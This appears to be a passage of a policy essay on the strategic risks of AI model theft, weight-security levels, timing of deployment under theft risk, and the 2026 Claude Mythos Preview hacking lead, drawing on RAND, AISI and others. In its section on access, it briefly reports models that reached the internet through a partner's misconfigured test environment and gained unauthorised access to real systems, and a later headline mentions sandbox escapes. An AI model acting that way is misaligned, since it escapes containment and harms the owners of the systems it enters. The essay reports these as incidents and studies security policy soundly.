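Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, extends the doubts to conventional war. Armies avoid being predictable, which limits what intelligence can achieve. Suppose an attacker can come from the north or the south, and the defender, who can guard only one side, chooses it by tossing a coin. An attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time on the unguarded side and 20 per cent on the guarded one. However clever the attacker is, it wins only half the time unless it finds out which side is guarded.

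Speed also has limits. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and nets. Weisiger expects any system that gives one side a large advantage to become the other side's main target, so an army using AGI would constantly need new equipment and would be limited by what its factories could produce. Even an army that wins may not achieve its country's political goals, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

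If these doubts are right, a thief gains less from a stolen model and its owner loses less, so there is little reason to attack before a theft. There are several objections, however:

- AI may be good at discovering how the coin fell. An attacker that can read the defender's messages or track its vehicles no longer has to guess. Weisiger accepts that AI could outperform people by the most in cyber conflict, though he expects disconnected systems to remain safe.
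- A small lead may not stay small. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the case that a leader whose AI automates AI research could increase its lead rapidly, then use it to interfere with its rivals' AI programmes and build up an overwhelming economic and military advantage. Past wars say little about a lead of that size.
- A leader that wants to keep its monopoly could sabotage data centres instead of conquering anyone, and the difficulty of occupying a country is no obstacle to that.

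In his chapter of the RAND volume, Karl Mueller warns that leaders could launch a preventive attack if they fear a rival is about to gain the ability to carry out a disarming strike. Because leaders act on what they believe, this could happen even if Fearon is right about the technology and no such strike is possible.

Mueller groups the ways to prevent such attacks into denial (making an attack less likely to work), punishment (threatening to retaliate) and reassurance (offering something that makes peace more attractive). Punishment is difficult if the victim cannot prove who was responsible, a particular problem with cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report also identifies attribution as among the main needs that emerged from another exercise, in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. A leader that secretly sabotages a suspected thief may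 expect to escape punishment because the sabotage would be hard to attribute.

### The Rideout strategy

Mueller later helped develop the idea of denial into a national strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is itself dangerous, because it drives an all-out race. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave later leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

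The name comes from nuclear strategy, where riding out an attack means absorbing it and retaliating afterwards instead of launching missiles on warning. A country could do the equivalent in AI if losing data centres, or facing a rival with equally good models, would not leave it at the rival's mercy.

In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, as Balents (2026) describes in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks rather than trying to prevent a future shift in power, but the strikes showed that a fairly weak state could reach data centres. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that a country's progress does not depend on a few sites. A single successful strike could almost stop a country's AI programme if it hit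 a site holding 80 per cent of the country's computing power, but would destroy only a tenth of that power if it were split equally among ten sites.

Resilience could also reduce the leader's reason to attack before a theft by making the theft less harmful. In the bargaining model, the leader has no reason to attack if theft shifts power by no more than the two sides would lose in a war, and better defences could keep the shift that small. This strategy works even if the spies always succeed, which is the main reason for a country that cannot keep its models secret to choose it.

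Spreading work over more data centres could increase the risk of theft, since it may mean keeping copies of the weights in more places, with more staff and connections to protect. *The Manhattan Trap* described the opposite danger, that guarding a project tightly in a few places makes it easier to destroy. A leader may therefore have to choose how much extra risk of theft to accept to reduce the risk of losing everything in an attack. Backup data centres that hold no weights until they are needed would ease this problem, but the leader would have to get the weights to them during a crisis.

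Resilience can also look threatening, because a country whose power grid and data centres can survive retaliation can attack at less risk. Its rival may see defensive preparations as a sign that it plans to strike. The preparations also take time, and a leader partway through them might feel safer in two years but still be tempted to act today. Spare data centres will also not protect a country if AI gives its rival a decisive advantage.

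The strategy also does not remove the dangers of haste. Brundage, another contributor to the RAND volume, argues that competition makes developers cut corners on safety and security. Even if a country can withstand an attack on its data centres, its companies may still rush unsafe systems into use.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr, 2026) proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances instead of threatening preventive war. Restraint partly answers the objection that a resilient country looks dangerous, but only if the rival believes the assurances.

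### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025 to explore a forecast, describes the theft of an AI model in detail. The leading state responds after the theft, which contrasts with the idea that a leader would rush to act before its model is stolen.

In the story, the American company OpenBrain has a model by January 2027, Agent-2, that greatly speeds up its AI research. About a month later, in February, Chinese spies and hackers steal Agent-2's weights. One of OpenBrain's own AI systems notices the unusual data transfer, and the company tells the White House.

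The American government does not attack China to prevent the theft. After the theft, it adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company. The attacks do little damage because China has already moved much of its computing power into a protected zone cut off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. OpenBrain meanwhile uses Agent-2 to build a better model, so the theft narrows the American lead without ending it.

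In the RAND study's terms, the cyberattacks are a limited attempt to preserve an advantage. They do not lead to war, and in both of the story's endings the two governments reach an agreement. The attacks fail because China's preparations made its AI programme hard to sabotage, which illustrates the rideout idea from China's side.

The response depends on OpenBrain detecting the theft immediately and expecting to have a better model soon. A real leader might lack these advantages, and a government without them would have more reason to act early.

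Before the theft, it is China that faces a "use it or lose it" choice. Its leaders believe they can probably steal OpenBrain's weights only once, because the company will notice and improve its security. They could steal the weaker Agent-1 immediately, or wait for a better model and risk losing the chance. They choose to wait and later steal Agent-2.

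## How the leader's own choices move the date of theft

OpenBrain, the leader in *AI 2027*, chooses how well to guard Agent-2, although spies choose when to steal it. A real leader also has some control over the theft lag, because it decides how much to spend on security, who may use its model and where to keep copies. These decisions affect use-it-or-lose-it pressure, since many ways of using a model quickly also make it easier to steal.

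### Five levels of security for weights

RAND's 2024 study set out five levels of security for model weights, each meant to stop a more capable attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What the attacker can spend on one operation | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Good passwords, encryption, secure email |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Industry best practice everywhere; weights only on servers, never on laptops |
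| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Fewer people with access; software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
| 5 | Those powers' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

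The insiders at level three have much smaller budgets than the gangs, but they already have access. Levels four and five differ in how badly a state wants the weights. The leading cyber powers can carry out more than a hundred level-four operations a year, but only a handful at level five. A rival that thought a stolen model would save it from domination would surely make the theft a top priority, so an AI leader should plan for level five.

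RAND says only that a level five system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach this level, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to get there. The experts it interviewed disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought level three would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most determined states.

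The higher security levels slow work down. At level four, preventing leaks takes priority over the company's other goals, and staff give up convenience so that the security team can check every remaining route to the weights, often by hand. At level five, an engineer could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical failure.

Stricter security is worth the delay it causes if it prevents enough theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it slows a developer's research by a fifth, which sets it back 2.4 months a year, and cuts the theft hazard from 15 to 5 per cent a month. The chance of a theft within the year then falls from 86 to 46 per cent. If a theft would erase six months of the developer's lead, the stricter security saves 2.4 months of lead on average, which only offsets the delay. If a theft would erase more than six months, the developer would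 come out ahead.

### Protecting the methods too

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds five security levels for a developer's methods, aimed at the same five kinds of attacker. Methods are harder to guard than weights. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes and can stay in a few guarded places, but a researcher can explain some important methods in a few sentences of conversation. The experts who advised on the study worried most about human sources, including staff whom a rival has bribed or planted and staff who talk too much. The main remedy is to divide the work into compartments so that few people know the whole.

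The first two levels add little burden and mostly match what well-run companies do already. The restrictions become noticeable at level three, where researchers can no longer use their own devices for research and must label and track sensitive documents. Level four restricts foreign travel, allows remote work only from approved places, requires a review before anyone publishes, and rules out AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. Level five ends remote work on the protected methods and may require staff to live on site. Nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments, which is a serious handicap in a field where progress often comes from combining ideas. The experts mostly agreed that these measures would be burdensome but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

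A developer might reasonably choose security level four for its weights and level two for its methods. That would delay the theft of its current model but do less to stop a rival from learning how to build a model of its own. A thief needs chips, data and good engineers to use stolen methods, but those methods can improve every model it builds afterwards.

Buildings with level-five security, vetted staff and separate suppliers can take years to arrange, so a leader that expects theft within months will not have them in time. But within days it can change who has access to its model. In the short run, its decisions about how to use the model may therefore affect the risk of theft more than its spending on security does.

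### Where developers stand

Developers do not publicly state which of RAND's security levels they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing level two and moving into level three, and that a few might have started on level four. *Against racing to AGI* similarly rated them at two or three. Both estimates are informal, but neither puts any company near the level needed to stop a determined state.

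When Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard for Claude Opus 4, it described the measures as protecting weights against non-state attackers. In May 2025 it also excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from what the standard had to stop, according to its record of policy changes. The standard therefore did not promise to prevent the kind of theft that would end a country's lead. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic's security must now cover insider threats. He also reports that Anthropic recommends that the industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, with a reference to RAND's level four. This recommendation doesn't mean Anthropic has reached level four.

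The security needed to meet each level also changes over time. RAND defined its attackers by the people and money available to them in 2024, and AI that can find security flaws may let ten people do what once took a hundred. A developer that leaves its security unchanged would then face a rising risk of theft. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document of the same name, finds that concern about AI hacking drove more of the changes in the document than anything else, including changes to its appendix on weight security.

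### Who can reach the model

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. To illustrate why the number matters, suppose each person with access has a 1 in 2,000 chance each month of leaking the weights, by choice or by mistake. The chance of theft is then 1 per cent a month with 20 people, about 5 per cent with 100 and about 15 per cent with 325. RAND suggests software that lets staff work with a model without being able to copy it, so that most of them would no longer count towards the total.

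A developer may also misjudge what people can do with their access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors could use Anthropic's models on platforms where its bioweapon filters did not run. The gap lasted eleven months, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that the company had not noticed it earlier. Chatting with a model does not expose its weights, but a company that misses such a gap for so long might also miss a route to the weights.

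Every extra site that holds the weights adds risk, because a thief needs only the least secure copy. Outside partners can also make mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment let Anthropic's models reach the internet, where they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. This was a failure of containment rather than of protection against theft, but a partner that holds a copy of the weights could make an equally simple mistake in guarding them.

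A developer can release a model to the public without handing over its weights, but it has to keep them running on machines that customers can reach over the internet. RAND notes that this limits how far the developer can isolate the weights. Even RAND's level-five design exempts models in public use from full isolation.

Keeping a model internal can also delay theft because less data has to leave the computers that hold its weights. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, and hardware limits outgoing data to what users need. If a thousand employees each receive 10,000 words a day, that is about 60 megabytes, and a thief who could use the whole allowance would need 91 years to get the weights out. If ten million customers each receive 1,000 words a day, the allowance is a thousand times larger and the thief would need 33 days. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits would work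 in practice. The advantage of internal use shrinks if the company runs many AI agents that produce far more text than its staff could read.

Keeping a model internal may make spies more eager to steal it, especially if it speeds up AI research, as in Banerjee's example. Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, that it does not plan to release. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent. Zvi mentions worry about accelerating others as one possible reason for holding Model 2 back. A thief who expects only one chance to steal, like the Chinese leaders in *AI 2027*, may wait for a model like this, though Banerjee would not be surprised if there were many chances.

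Military deployment could hasten or delay theft. Armed forces have isolated networks and vetted staff, and RAND's security level five already includes protection equivalent to that for top-secret material. A copy on such a network might be safer than the original at the company. But a model that helps to run drones, ships and headquarters has to be available in many places, some of which an enemy can capture. Using the model in an attack would also show the rival how valuable it would be to steal.

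Sharing the model with allies means it could also be stolen from governments whose security the leader does not control. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, came to Los Alamos with the British team. If the risk of theft at home is 5 per cent a month and each of three allies adds an independent risk of 2 per cent, the combined risk is nearly 11 per cent a month, and the expected time to a theft falls from 20 months to about nine. The leader could reduce this risk by keeping the weights at home and letting allies use the model remotely, but the allies would then depend on a connection that the leader could cut.

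A leader that publishes its model's weights immediately loses exclusive access to the model. Publishing its methods shortens the lead by helping the rival build its own model sooner. Outsiders may also work out some methods from a model's behaviour, even if the leader doesn't publish them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods developers should publish, because openness also helps science.

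### How haste can bring the theft forward

Suppose the chance of theft is 5 per cent a month while only a small team has access to the model, and 15 per cent a month once armed forces, agencies and companies are using it widely. The expected time until a theft is one divided by the monthly chance, so it falls from 20 months to under seven with wide use.

Suppose the government wrongly believes that the hazard is already 15 per cent while the small team still holds the model. It expects to lose its lead in under seven months, so it orders everyone to start using the model at once. This raises the hazard to 15 per cent. If the model is stolen a few months later, officials will probably conclude that they were right to hurry, even though hurrying helped cause the theft.

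Wide use can still be worthwhile. If the model is valuable only while the leader alone has it, wide use must produce more than three times as much value each month to make up for the shorter time before a theft. That threshold doesn't apply to gains that survive a theft. Suppose the leader could repair the worst flaws in its power grid and banks in two months of wide use and then withdraw access. This would raise the chance of a theft over those two months from 10 per cent to 28, which might be worth it for permanent repairs, provided that no forgotten copies remain.

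Preparing for war looks worse on these numbers. If the armed forces need six months of wide access to turn the model into plans and trained units, there is a 62 per cent chance that the rival has a copy before they are ready. In that case, the leader would have given up much of its advantage before it could use the model.

However, guarding the model closely might not remove the motive to attack. In the bargaining model's invented example, war is better than peace for the leader if the theft hazard is above one in nine a year, or about 1 per cent a month. The theft hazard for even the closely held AI model is well above that. To remove the motive, the leader would have to make its security far better or reduce the harm that a theft would do.

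### What starts the clock

How quickly the leader should use a finished model depends on whether the countdown to theft begins at training or at deployment. Suppose a rival will have a copy six months after the countdown begins. The leader finishes training in January and needs three months of testing and staff training before it can use the model well.

If the copy arrives six months after training ends, it arrives in July, and a leader that isn't ready to use the model until April has only three months of exclusive use. It would do better to prepare with an older model, improve its security, and finish training the new one only when it is ready to use it. It would then have the full six months, because none would pass with the finished model unused.

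If the theft comes six months after deployment, the leader can finish the model in January, prepare until April and still have exclusive use of it until October. It has no reason to rush in January, and could wait longer if it found a safety problem. The main limit on waiting is that the rival may catch up through its own research, without stealing the model.

In practice, different kinds of copying begin at different times.

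| What the rival copies | When the risk begins | Does delaying deployment help? |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | When researchers first discuss them, often before training | Very little |
| Weights | During training, when early versions already exist | Partly, because fewer people and machines have access |
| Outputs, by distillation | When outsiders can use the model | Yes |

A leader that cannot tell whether spies are already in its network may misjudge when the risk of theft begins. If it thinks the model is safe until deployment but the risk of theft is already 15 per cent a month, waiting three months gives the rival a 39 per cent chance of stealing the model before the leader has used it. If it wrongly thinks the risk began with training and deploys early, it may cause a theft that would otherwise have come much later. Looking for intruders before deciding is therefore worth some delay,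 although finding none does not prove that there are none.

### A rival that catches up without stealing weights

Even perfect security would not preserve a lead forever. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, his term for the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast when the follower is far behind and slows as the follower gets close.

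A leader that stops therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. In the simplest version of the model, where the follower's own research has a constant speed, the follower catches a halted leader after this many months:

T = ln(1 + u) / d

Here d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, both measured when the leader stops.

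Suppose the follower is 29.4 steps behind. Its own research adds 1 step a month, and diffusion closes 13.3 per cent of the gap each month, which is about 3.9 steps in the first month. At that combined speed of 4.9 steps a month, the follower is six months behind. But if the leader stops, the gap shrinks, so diffusion adds less each month. After six months the gap is about 9 steps and diffusion adds 1.2 steps a month. The follower catches up after about 12 months.

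Gan's full model also includes computing power that doubles every six months and AI that speeds up AI research. He assumes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. With these assumptions, his model implies that diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. That figure depends heavily on the assumed catch-up time. In the simple version of the model, a follower that was six months behind and caught up in nine months would get only 58 per cent of its progress from diffusion.

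If a follower starts six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months. It has to make the same progress that the leader made in the past six months, but it takes less time because it has more chips now than the leader had then.

The leader can influence both sources of the follower's progress, which are diffusion and the follower's own research. In Gan's calibration, halving diffusion, for instance by guarding methods better, extends the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5 months. The United States also partly determines how much computing power China has. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that publishes on AI risks, expects American chips to supply about two thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy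 some of these chips legally, smuggle others and rent most of the rest in data centres abroad.

A government that believes it has only six months left because its rival is six months behind may therefore be in too much of a hurry. In Gan's calibration, it could stop work for a year before the rival drew level. But Gan treats copying as a steady flow and does not model a sudden theft of weights. Stopping would make such a theft more damaging, because the leader's model would remain the best in the world and a stolen copy would not become outdated. If the chance of theft is 5 per cent a month, the chance of one during those 12 months is 46 per cent.

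The safety margin also shrinks during a long pause. If both countries stop and the follower then resumes in secret, it needs 12 months to catch up if it resumes at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumes after a year, and 5.7 months if it resumes after two. The gap between their models stays the same while both are paused, but the follower gets more chips, so it can close the gap faster.

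### How far behind China is

Estimates of China's lag differ partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Lag | How it is measured |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | 6.5 months | How long ago American models had the scores that the best Chinese models get now, across dozens of tests |
| 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | About 13 months | What researchers would expect from China's computing power alone |
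| David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser | 6 to 9 months | A statement made to argue that every month counts |
| Covino and Delaney | 7 to 10 months | Expert estimates made after DeepSeek's success |
| Gan | 6 months | An assumption about an unnamed follower |

Comparing test scores gives the most direct evidence, but it covers only models that someone has tested. If American companies keep their best models to themselves, the real gap between the two countries' capabilities may be wider. China's lag may also differ between subjects, such as hacking and mathematics, which an average doesn't show. Even with equal scores, the two countries would not have equal power, because the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power and can run many more copies of its models.

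80,000 Hours attributes the difference between 13 months and 6.5 mainly to distillation, citing an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap. This affects how much of its lead the United States would lose if weights were stolen. The next table uses the same invented risks of theft as before, 5 per cent a month for a closely held model and 15 per cent for a widely used one, but the lead now ends when the weights are stolen or the rival catches up by other means, whichever comes first.

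| When the rival catches up without a theft | Expected lead if closely held | Expected lead if widely used | How many times more valuable each month of wide use must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 months | 6.7 months | 3.0 |
| After 13 months | 9.7 months | 5.9 months | 1.7 |
| After 6.5 months | 5.7 months | 4.3 months | 1.3 |

With a rival only 6.5 months behind, the leader loses less than a month and a half of its expected lead by using the model widely. Fear of theft should therefore give it little reason to hold the model back or to hurry, since most of the lead would soon disappear anyway. If the United States stopped distillation and the lag grew to 13 months, the leader would lose nearly four months of expected lead through wide use. Stopping distillation would therefore make it more important to guard the weights, and would probably give China more reason to steal them.

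## Claude Mythos Preview and the cyber lead of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that was exceptionally good at hacking, and warned that others would soon have similar models. Anthropic expected rivals to build these models themselves rather than steal its model's weights, but the incentive to hurry is much the same, because either would end its exclusive use of the ability. Since hacking has military uses, this is a real case of a short AI lead that a state might want to exploit.

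### Danzig's perishable advantage

In *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security* (2025), Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy who sits on RAND's board, warned that the American government was failing to prepare for AI's effect on computer security. AI automates both the defence of software and attacks on it, and people disagree about which will benefit more in the long run. In a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig argued that preparation is urgent because, in either case, whoever develops these capabilities first has an advantage that is "significant but perishable".

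He said the first mover can use it to repair its own systems before anyone attacks them. It can also place exploits in an opponent's software to deter the opponent from attacking. An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw against the owner, for example to take control of a computer.

Danzig doesn't expect anyone to win this contest for good, because attackers and defenders will keep adapting. He also calls AI "spiky", meaning that it improves quickly at some tasks and slowly at others. A lead with military value can therefore appear in one field, such as hacking, long before AI matches people at everything. The "wonder weapon" in Jim Mitre's Senate testimony was a purely offensive lead of this kind. His example, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), was an AI capability extremely good at finding and exploiting weaknesses.

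The two uses conflict because American and Chinese organisations run much of the same software. If American engineers find a flaw in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, and publish a fix, Chinese engineers can install it too, and American spies lose a way into Chinese computers. If an intelligence agency keeps the flaw secret, American computers stay exposed to anyone else who finds it. Deterrence is also difficult, because the opponent has to believe that the exploits exist, but evidence of them may help it find and fix the flaws they rely on.

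### What the tests found

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April without releasing it to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced Anthropic's plan for using the model, claimed that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had reasons to exaggerate the model's abilities, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested it independently.

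AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second test, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

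These simulations were easier than real attacks because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. This failure shows little about its skill with such equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems on the way.

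In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better, finishing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend, but AISI could not tell whether progress had permanently sped up. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could no longer measure its limit with them.

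Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of skill at developing exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on that skill, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. The research organisation was less sure that the model was much better than earlier ones at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations rose in May to 262 per cent above its 2025 level, but Anthropic was paying for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws.

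The model's lead was therefore clearest in building exploits, the skill that matters most to an attacker. A defender can repair a flaw without an exploit, although a working one proves the flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks such proof helped Mythos Preview raise fewer false alarms, which saves defenders time.

### How soon others caught up

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Later in the year, 80,000 Hours expected China to match Mythos within months.

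OpenAI was close behind from the start. The Decoder reported that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both completed about 22 steps of The Last Ones. Epoch AI notes that the version Anthropic's partners received was much better at developing exploits than this first one.

The first sign of a Chinese model catching up came in July. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, a hundred days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, found that the model finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts.

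| Model | Attempts that finished The Last Ones | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | about 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | – | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (China) | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Best American models by July | 6 or 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was much further behind at developing exploits. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, it never succeeded in running code of its own choosing, which is the most serious kind of attack. The best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41. So a Chinese company had reproduced one of Mythos Preview's achievements within about three months, but had not matched it at exploit development, where Mythos Preview's lead was largest.

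AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed ones at hacking. It found that on small tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier, and on simulated networks it matched those released nearly seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to 10 months. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can use the same abilities without safeguards.

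With a lag of four to seven months, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned against that inference because its comparison did not show whether open models could repeat April's large jump. Its estimate also covers only published models. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that China might well have very good models it keeps private.

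A rival may become dangerous to poorly defended targets before its best model equals the leader's, because a cheaper model lets an attacker make more attempts. AISI spent about $85 on each full attempt at a simulated network with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $1.19 with the Chinese DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could make about 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

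For the same reason, a defender cannot rely on the leader staying ahead. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported another version in November. New models may preserve America's lead, but they don't protect a hospital that hasn't fixed the flaws an older model could exploit.

### Who got the model, and what they repaired

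Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to organisations that could use it for defence. It named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic offered them free use worth up to $100 million and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source software. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

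Anthropic's use of the lead was also partly commercial. It planned to charge participants for the model once the free use ran out, and it launched a separate security product based on its public models. In October it opened its most capable models to security professionals who pass its checks.

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. It also found a way for an ordinary user to take complete control of a Linux machine. Developers fixed both problems. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), which Anthropic published on 22 May, reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. By then, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

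Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly, because volunteers maintain a lot of it and someone has to check each report. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers by 22 May, and they had repaired 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) noted how few flaws had been repaired and complained that Anthropic had not published the details behind the figures it asked people to trust.

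The backlog had grown by autumn. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found in open-source software. It had reported 5,087 of them and knew that 629 had been fixed. These figures cover all Claude models, not just Mythos Preview.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public list. The two counts differ in what they include, and some maintainers repair a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic had also added 4,613 entries to the list since September, most of them too recent to expect a repair yet. But it had marked only 15 more flaws as fixed in the same period, which suggests that recent reports alone do not explain the backlog.

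Some reports were wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 and had examined 34 by early November. He judged that 19 of those were not security flaws and confirmed six as minor flaws. Curl's developers had already checked their code with other AI tools, so curl is an unusually hard test for a new model. But a volunteer who has to reject false reports has less time to repair real flaws.

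Companies that fix their own software can move faster. Customers of Anthropic's security product fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that was already public. Having enough people to check and install fixes seems to have mattered more than having the best model.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a bank's software has 200 flaws that a hostile state could exploit with a model like Mythos Preview. The state will have such a model in six months. The bank can begin repairs now or in three months.

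| Repairs per month | When the bank begins | Flaws left when the hostile state gets its model | Further time until the last repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | now | 20 | 3 weeks |
| 30 | in 3 months | 110 | nearly 4 months |
| 10 | now | 140 | 14 months |
| 10 | in 3 months | 170 | 17 months |

Starting three months earlier shortens the bank's exposure by three months, while tripling its rate of repair shortens it by more than 13. Early access to a model is therefore most valuable to a defender that can act on what it finds. A leader that wants to defend itself quickly should hire engineers as well as distribute the model.

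### What governments did, and what they asked for

Some of what governments and companies said about Mythos Preview in 2026 was advice to others. That advice is weaker evidence of how a lead gets used than what they did themselves.

| Who | What they did | What they asked others to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gave selected organisations access and reported flaws | Asked governments to help keep America and its allies ahead in AI |
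| US Commerce Department | Put export controls on two later Anthropic models | – |
| AISI | Tested models and published the results | Urged organisations to install updates, limit access to their systems and keep logs |
| Five Eyes | Issued a joint warning | Told company boards to make sure their defences would work in a real attack, and to use AI to strengthen them |
| Danzig, in 2025 | – | Urged the Pentagon to build expertise and act quickly |

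Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that the Dutch government raised concerns about Mythos Preview's ability to build a complete attack by itself. It also reports that Anthropic began letting its partners share their findings with regulators.

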